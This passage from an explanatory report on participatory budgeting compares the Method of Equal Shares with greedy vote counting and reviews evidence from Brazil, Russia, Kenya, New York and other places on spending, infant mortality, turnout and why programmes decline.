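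In 345 votes with suitable labels, Maharjan and colleagues also found that equal shares cut the share of the budget spent on public space by an average of 7 percentage points, on urban greenery by 6 and on public transport by 5. Welfare, culture and education gained. The greedy rule had given the first group a larger share of the budget than its share of the proposals, and the second group a smaller one, so the shift can be seen as a correction. But equal shares may underfund things a city needs, such as a safe crossing or a cooler square, that cost a lot, cannot be built in small pieces and benefit many people who never vote. The losses were smaller in Wieliczka and Aarau, where people knew the rule when they proposed projects. A city could also pay for large works from its ordinary budget and leave smaller ones to participatory budgeting.

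Funding many small projects creates more work for staff. In Aarau, they had to support seventeen projects instead of seven, for the same CHF 50,000.

### Explaining the result

Anybody can check the result of the greedy rule by reading down the list of votes. With the Method of Equal Shares, a project can lose despite having more votes than a winning one, and its proposer needs to know why. Aarau's officials wrote that the mechanism was hard to explain and understand, and advised making sure in future that proposers and voters can both follow it.

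Wieliczka published a percentage for each project showing how close it came to winning, and gave reasons for the most surprising defeats. Supporters of a nature trail in Pawlikowice, for example, could read that 43 per cent of them had also backed a popular planting scheme, which took 40,000 złoty of their money and left them with 93,900 for a trail that cost 100,000. Boehmer and colleagues want cities to also tell each losing proposer what would have changed the result, such as a lower cost or more supporters. The number of extra supporters needed is hard to give because it depends on who they are, since someone who has already spent their whole share on other winners adds nothing.

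People seem to like the results of the Method of Equal Shares more readily than they follow its arithmetic. Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, showed 180 students in Zurich two possible outcomes of a fictional vote on 24 projects, one from the greedy rule and one from the Method of Equal Shares, labelled only "Method A" and "Method B". Some students then read how the two methods work, some saw charts of how much each voter got, and others saw how the money was split between districts and topics. Afterwards the students judged the Method of Equal Shares to be fairer.

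The labels kept the method's name from influencing the students, but the students had no stake in the money, judged only one pair of outcomes, and saw charts that drew their attention to what the method does well. Peters was also one of the researchers. Aarau tested the method with real money, though only a small amount. In a representative survey after the vote, residents' average answer on whether to keep the method was 6.49 on a scale from 1 to 10, which is mild support.

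## What participatory budgeting has changed, and why programmes fail

Recounting old ballots can show how another rule would have divided the same money, but not whether residents are better off for having had a vote. The council might have chosen much the same works without one. Porto Alegre's best-known figures do not settle this. According to the World Bank, the share of households with access to water services rose from 80 to 98 per cent between 1989 and 1996, and the share of the population on municipal sewers rose from 46 to 85 per cent. Those were the first years of participatory budgeting there, but public services were improving across much of Brazil at the same time. To separate the effect of participatory budgeting from that wider trend, researchers have to compare cities that adopted it with similar cities that did not.

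### Health and sanitation in Brazil

*The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality* (Gonçalves, 2013) covers 3,650 areas between 1990 and 2004. Most were single municipalities, and 228 of the areas used participatory budgeting at some point. Gonçalves compared the change in each area after adoption with the change over the same years in areas without the practice. The estimates also allow for the mayor's party, budget size and trends within each state.

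Adopting areas raised the share of their budgets that went to health and sanitation by 3.3 percentage points, a large shift given that the average area spent 11 per cent on them in 1990. Total spending per person did not change significantly, so the money came mainly from housing, education and administration. Infant deaths fell by about 2 for every 1,000 infants, or 9 per cent of the 1990 rate. The shift matches what residents asked for. Porto Alegre's assemblies put basic sanitation among their top three priorities in every year but one from 1992 to 2001.

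Adopters were not typical places, however. In 1991 they had on average 228,000 more people than the other areas, their urban share was 27 points higher, and their adults had 1.7 more years of schooling (the average over all areas was 3.1 years). Cities like these might have cut infant deaths faster anyway, so Gonçalves repeated the analysis with narrower comparisons:

| Sample | Areas | Extra share of the budget for health and sanitation | Fall in infant deaths per 1,000 |
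|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 3,650 | 3.3 points | 2 |
| Adopters and areas with similar incomes | 453 | 2.0 points | 1 |
| Adopters and areas with similar schooling | 440 | 1.9 points | 1 |
| Adopters only, using the different dates at which they had a programme | 228 | 1.2 points | 1 |

The effect on spending shrinks by almost two-thirds from the first row to the last but doesn't vanish. The three smaller estimates for infant deaths are significant only at the 10 per cent level. Even the last row doesn't separate the effect of the vote from the effect of the mayor's own priorities. Brazilian mayors decide alone whether to start participatory budgeting, and a mayor who wants to help poor neighbourhoods may both start it and build sewers for that reason. Controlling for the mayor's party removes only part of this problem. The accounts also usually counted street paving as health and sanitation,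 because it tended to accompany sewer works, so some of the extra money probably went on roads.

The extra spending explains little of the fall in infant deaths. Gonçalves estimates that moving 3.3 per cent of a budget into health and sanitation would prevent 0.1 to 0.5 deaths per 1,000 infants, out of a total effect of about 2. Explaining the rest depends on a further finding that each real spent on health did about four times as much good in areas with participatory budgeting. Residents who watch over a project may well get more out of the money, but a city with a competent health department would produce the same pattern, whoever chose the projects.

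*Improving Social Well-Being Through New Democratic Institutions* (Touchton and Wampler, 2014) covers the 253 Brazilian cities with more than 100,000 people from 1989 to 2008. It matches cities that used participatory budgeting with cities of similar size, wealth, politics and region that did not. The cities that used it spent 6 per cent more per person on health and sanitation, and their infant mortality was 11 per cent lower. After eight years or more, the spending gap grew to 23 per cent, and infant mortality was 19 per cent lower than in cities that had used participatory budgeting for less than four years.

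The effect may grow over time because residents and officials get better at participatory budgeting. But mayors can drop a programme whenever they like, and if they tend to do so when money is short or works go unbuilt, only the healthier programmes reach their eighth year. The growing effect would then partly reflect which programmes survived.

An earlier study, *Voice, Votes, and Resources* (Boulding and Wampler, 2010), found much less. In Brazil's 220 largest cities, adopters spent a slightly higher share of their budgets on health and education, but there was little evidence of better outcomes. Brian Wampler also worked on the later study, which covers more years and uses the matched comparison. Those are good reasons to prefer it, but its result would be more secure if both studies had found it.

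Brazil also changed its constitution in 2000 to set a minimum for municipal health spending. Clarke, Rocha and Szklo (2024), in *Does Increasing Public Spending in Health Improve Health?*, found that this increased health resources and reduced infant mortality, which makes it more believable that a shift towards health saves lives. But some cities were therefore spending more on health because the law required it, and this is hard to separate from the effect of residents' demands. The amendment can't explain everything, since the gap in health spending between Gonçalves's adopters and other areas opened after 1996, but it was in force during the last years of that study and much of Touchton and Wampler's period.

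### Two randomised trials

Random assignment avoids the problem of mayors choosing for themselves whether to adopt participatory budgeting. From 2006 a Russian law gave rural settlements their own elected governments and budgets and required public hearings before each budget. Beuermann and Amelina used the reform to run an experiment in 109 settlements in three regions, reported in *Does Participatory Budgeting Improve Decentralized Public Service Delivery?* (2014). They randomly assigned 22 settlements to receive 36 hours of training in participatory budgeting for their officials, and 22 more to receive the same training plus two full-time consultants for a year. The other 65 got no help.

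Training alone did not get the process going. None of those 22 settlements produced the action plan that completes the planning stage, while all 22 with consultants did. The effects of the consultants then depended on the region:

| Effect of training plus consultants | Penza (9 settlements) | Perm and Adygea (13 settlements) |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who attended a public meeting | up 13 points | no clear change |
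| Local tax revenue per person | up $37 | up $30 |
| Spending per person on roads, housing, utilities and waste | up $30 | no clear change |
| Satisfaction with local services | higher | no clear change |

Roads, housing and waste were residents' top priorities, and in Penza spending on them rose to almost three times the level in settlements without help. Beuermann and Amelina argue that this happened in Penza because its settlements had governed themselves for ten years, whereas those in Perm and Adygea were setting up their governments that same year and had no capacity to spare. This is plausible, but Penza is one region with nine assisted settlements, and it differs from the other two in other ways too.

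Beuermann and Amelina interpret the extra tax revenue as a sign that people pay more willingly when they have a say. But in Perm and Adygea revenue rose by almost as much, although satisfaction with services and spending on residents' priorities did not rise. The training covered sources of revenue and the consultants knew fiscal planning, so they may only have helped officials collect taxes that people already owed. The final survey came in November 2007, after one budget cycle, so the experiment doesn't show whether any effects lasted after the consultants left.

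*Designing Local Democracy for Health* (Touchton and Grillos, 2026) describes a far larger trial in Elgeyo-Marakwet County, Kenya, in which 200 randomly chosen villages each received a health project worth about $1,000, such as water pipes or latrines. In a third of the villages, the researchers picked the project that ranked first in a household survey. In another third, residents voted at a meeting, and in the rest, residents discussed the options at length before voting. About 1,800 other villages kept the county's usual procedure, in which officials decide.

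| How the village's project was chosen | Infant deaths per 1,000 births, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| By officials, as usual | 14.4 | 13.5 |
| By household survey | 14.1 | 11.6 |
| By vote | 15.3 | 10.3 |
| By discussion, then vote | 14.9 | 9.6 |

Touchton and Grillos estimate an average fall of 22 per cent, which they say prevented about 30 infant deaths in a year. The figure of 30 looks too high, because at these rates it would take almost 9,000 births a year, or about 44 in each village. The county had about 454,000 people at the 2019 census and has about 2,000 villages, so an average village has about 230 residents and perhaps six or seven births a year. At that size, the 200 villages would lose about 20 infants in a normal year, and the measured fall would amount to four or five deaths, which could easily be chance. The villages in the trial may have been larger than average, since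 the researchers interviewed about 150 households in each, but even if they were three times as large, the fall would amount to only about 13 deaths.

The comparison with the other 1,800 villages also can't separate the effect of having a say from the effect of getting a health project, because the 200 villages were guaranteed both. Comparing the three formats avoids this problem. Mortality fell further in the villages that met and voted than in those that only answered a survey, by a statistically significant margin, but all three groups picked broadly similar projects. Touchton and Grillos infer that taking part made residents more willing to act together on health, though that effect would have to be strong to prevent so many infant deaths.

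Touchton, McNulty and Wampler (2024), in *Participatory budgeting and well-being*, reviewed the evidence from several countries and found very few rigorous comparisons with large samples. They concluded that participatory budgeting can improve people's lives, but only with suitable rules and favourable local conditions.

### What a small budget can do

The Brazilian results came from programmes with a lot of money. Touchton and Wampler report that residents decided on between 10 and 100 per cent of new capital spending, and up to about 15 per cent of the whole budget. Polish law requires at least 0.5 per cent of the budget. Cambridge, Massachusetts, now offers $500,000 out of a budget of about $1 billion, or 0.05 per cent.

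These shares limit what a vote can do directly. If residents of a Polish city at the legal minimum spent their whole participatory budget on health, they would raise health's share of the city budget by half a percentage point. Cambridge residents would raise it by a twentieth of a point. Gonçalves's estimates of the increase in Brazil range from 1.2 to 3.3 points. Cambridge also already has sewers and clean water, so its residents vote for other things. The effect on infant mortality in Brazil therefore can't carry over to these cities through direct spending.

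Hearing from residents through participatory budgeting might also change how officials spend the rest of the budget. The Russian experiment is the best evidence for this, but the process there covered each settlement's entire budget, and each settlement had two consultants to run it. A council that sets aside a tiny fund for residents can ignore them when it writes the rest of the budget.

New York is a better guide to small programmes. Since 2011 some city council members have each let residents decide how to spend about $1 million of the capital money the member controls. Carolin Hagelskamp and colleagues found that members who did this went on to spend larger shares of their capital money on schools, street improvements and public housing. The members volunteered, so they may already have been changing their priorities, and the finding concerns only a very small part of the city's budget.

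Carolina Johnson, Jacob Carlson and Sonya Reynolds studied whether participatory budgeting in New York made people more likely to vote in ordinary elections. They matched participants with similar registered voters in districts that did not offer it. They estimated that taking part raised the probability of voting by about 8 percentage points on average, and by more among groups that usually vote less, such as young people and those on low incomes. Matching can't rule out that participants may have been about to take more interest in politics anyway. If 2 per cent of a district's adults take part, a gain of 8 points among them raises the district's turnout by only 0.16 points.

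### Who turns up

A big city can realistically expect about 2 per cent of its residents to take part. In Porto Alegre, with about 1.2 million people, fewer than a thousand attended in each of the first two years. Attendance reached 8,000 in 1992 and more than 20,000 a year by the end of the decade, still under 2 per cent of the population. In Budapest, 28,943 people voted in 2024, also under 2 per cent. Gonçalves reports that participation in small and mid-sized Brazilian municipalities often reached 20 per cent or more. Akallah and Tap (2025) note that people rarely take part when a city offers the chance, and that researchers still know little about why.

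Low turnout matters less if the people who vote resemble those who don't. In Porto Alegre they differed. A 2002 survey by Cidade, a local organisation, found that people at the assemblies were poorer and less skilled than the average resident. They were also more often women, retired, members of associations and sympathisers of the Workers' Party. The poor had good reason to come, since the formula for dividing the money favoured neighbourhoods that lacked services. But the councillors whom the assemblies elected to negotiate with the city were typically better educated or better paid than the average resident.

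A modern project ballot usually has no such formula. Separate district budgets protect areas where few people vote, but nothing corrects for uneven turnout between groups within a district. A school that can email every parent has an advantage over tenants without such a network, and that advantage remains whichever way the votes are counted.

### What reaches the ballot

Officials' checks before the vote can remove a large share of what residents propose. In Helsinki's first citywide round, in 2018 and 2019, residents submitted 1,273 ideas. About 840 of them, or two-thirds, passed the city's first check. Workshops of residents and staff combined these into 296 plans for the ballot, and 44 won funding. The totals don't separate rejected ideas that were impossible from those that were merely unwelcome, but residents could judge this if the city published its reason for each rejection.

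It is harder to detect when officials rewrite a proposal than when they reject it. If a resident asks for a street without cars and the ballot offers a street with planters, the proposal has been changed without being formally rejected. In Brazil officials could also add works of their own, and the mayor's team wrote the final budget together with the residents' council. Gonçalves lists clear, openly debated selection criteria among the conditions for success, because officials can otherwise present a political choice as a technical one.

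A government can also hold every meeting the law requires without giving residents any influence. The Russian settlements that got no help held an average of six public meetings in 2006, and 55 per cent of the residents surveyed had attended at least one. None of these settlements produced the action plan. Kenya's 2010 constitution requires public participation in county budgets, but Touchton and Grillos say that only a few counties let residents make binding decisions through a structured process, and that others hold token consultations.

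### Works that arrive late or never

Winning the vote doesn't guarantee that a project goes ahead. Brazilian budgets authorise spending but don't compel it, so a mayor could leave out works that residents had chosen. The assemblies therefore elected delegates to follow each project and report delays. Cities that use a simple ballot often have nobody doing this.

Cities seldom publish how many winning projects they finish or how late, so it is hard to say how common delays and unfinished projects are. In Porto Alegre, attendance rose from under 1,000 to 8,000 once the city began to build what the first assemblies had asked for. Delays probably reduce participation, since residents still waiting for last year's crossing have little reason to propose something new. When Porto Alegre suspended participatory budgeting in 2017, its government said it lacked the money to carry out works that residents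 had already chosen.

In the Kenyan trial, by contrast, every village got its project within six months. An outside research organisation bought the materials and hired the builders, so the villages didn't depend on county procurement. This is a good reason to expect weaker results from an ordinary programme, in which the county does this work.

### When the money or the mayor goes

Participatory budgeting spread quickly in Brazil, but programmes were never secure. Gonçalves counts 12 municipalities with a programme in 1989–92 and 169 in 2001–04, when those municipalities held 27 per cent of the population. In every four-year term, some municipalities started programmes and others ended them. A new mayor could end a programme without asking the city's legislature.

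Politics explains part of the later decline, since the Workers' Party had made the practice its trademark, but Porto Alegre's programme lasted twelve years after the party lost the 2004 election there. *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* attributes the decline to legislation that reduced mayors' discretion over their budgets, and supports this with data on municipalities over time. Tight budgets seem to have limited the practice even in its peak years. Only 78 of the 186 Workers' Party mayors in 2001–04 used participatory budgeting. The others typically had wage bills and debts that left nothing for new works, or had to govern in coalition with other parties.

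The legal minimum for health spending is a limit of this kind. Clarke and colleagues estimate that it reduced infant mortality, but it also left mayors with less money to put before an assembly. The law may have reduced participatory budgeting in Brazilian cities, although it guaranteed every city part of what the assemblies had been demanding.

Cambridge's programme shrank without a change of government. The city halved its participatory budgeting fund to $500,000, as Metcalf reported in September (*Cambridge halves participatory budgeting to $500,000 as 13th annual cycle kicks off*, 2026). The fund started with the same amount in 2014, but inflation has made that worth considerably less. The city kept the process and called for new proposals (CBS News, *Cambridge seeking ideas from community to spend $500,000 on projects*, 2026).

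An assistant city manager said that Cambridge needed to find "seven to eight million dollars" as costs rose (Chen, 2026, *Cambridge Proposes FY28 Budget Priorities Amid Budget Warnings*). The half million it took from residents' projects is 6 or 7 per cent of that. This money is easy to cut because no department loses staff and nobody yet knows which projects will go unfunded. But the city still has to collect ideas, check them and run a vote, so a smaller fund means more overhead for each dollar spent on projects.

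Other cities are starting or expanding programmes. Zagreb ran its first pilot in the autumn of 2026. *Na stolu je 1,7 milijuna eura, stiglo 500 ideja kako ih potrošiti* (Tipura, 2026) reports that residents submitted 500 ideas, those from 13 districts reached the final stage, and voting ran until 22 November. The budget of €1.7 million is a little over €2 per inhabitant. The headline quotes the city's leadership as having wanted this since it came to power in 2021, yet the pilot took five years to begin. *Participatory budgeting moves beyond the pilot stage in Albuquerque* (Frederick, 2026) reports that one of the city's council districts has completed a second round.

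New York holds a citywide vote in addition to those in its council districts, and the citywide vote has continued under a new mayor. Each year, residents aged 11 and over decide how to spend millions of dollars from the mayor's budget. WNYC's *The vote is in for The People's Money* covered the 2026 winners. Voters added the commission that runs the process to the city charter in 2018, so a mayor can reduce the fund but can't easily abolish the process. Chicago's process has less protection. Each of the city's 50 ward representatives gets $1.5 million a year for local works, and CBS News' *Chicago alders get $1.5 million for their wards each year* (2026) reports that residents can help choose the projects in most cases. Wards whose representatives prefer to decide alone don't hold a vote.

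Peru has the strongest legal protection for participatory budgeting, since national law requires local governments to use it. The process has continued through eight presidents since 2017 and an attempted coup, according to the National Civic League's *The Quiet Power of Participatory Democracy*. But as the Russian hearings show, a legal requirement can keep the meetings going without ensuring that they affect decisions.

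### The case that defenders make

Defenders of participatory budgeting argue that its benefits go beyond the projects it funds, because people who take part learn how a budget works, trust the result more and return with better proposals. Wampler, Touchton and Kumar (2021), in *How Participatory Budgeting Can Improve Governance and Well-Being*, draw on studies from Brazil, the United States, South Korea and Peru to argue that it improves local government when it is well designed and conditions are favourable. Those qualifications are reasonable, but they make the claim hard to test, because any programme that fails can be called badly designed.

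The Kenyan trial offers the clearest evidence on trust. The researchers asked residents whether the decision had been fair, and later counted how many came to a day of voluntary work to clean and maintain the project:

| How the village's project was chosen | Called the process fair | Average number at the work day |
|---|---|---|
| By officials, as usual | 44% | 28 |
| By household survey | 68% | 51 |
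| By vote | 84% | 74 |
| By discussion, then vote | 91% | 87 |

The first row is a poor comparison, because the work days in those villages were only symbolic or run by local leaders. The other three groups all received a project of the same value, so gratitude for the money can't explain the differences between them. People may tell interviewers what they think they want to hear, but clearing a water pipe takes effort, and residents who had met and decided together did more of this work.

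The evidence on whether proposals improve is mixed. In Penza, officials' priorities moved closer to those of residents. The average overlap between the two groups' top three priorities was 68 per cent in settlements without help and 20 points higher in those with it. In Kenya, discussion seems to have changed how people felt about the choice more than the choice itself.

Learning should also produce lasting organisations. Touchton and Wampler found 8 per cent more civil society groups in Brazilian cities that used participatory budgeting. They tested whether this was because cities with more groups were more likely to adopt it, but the number of groups did not predict adoption. Their counts come only from 2002 and 2005, so they can't show groups forming after a programme began.

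Most of this evidence comes from places where people met, argued and followed the public works afterwards, which the usual project ballot doesn't require. The New York study is the main sign that taking part in a small programme can change later behaviour. But its voters could also join assemblies and help write proposals, so it is unclear how much of the 8-point rise would remain if they had only voted.
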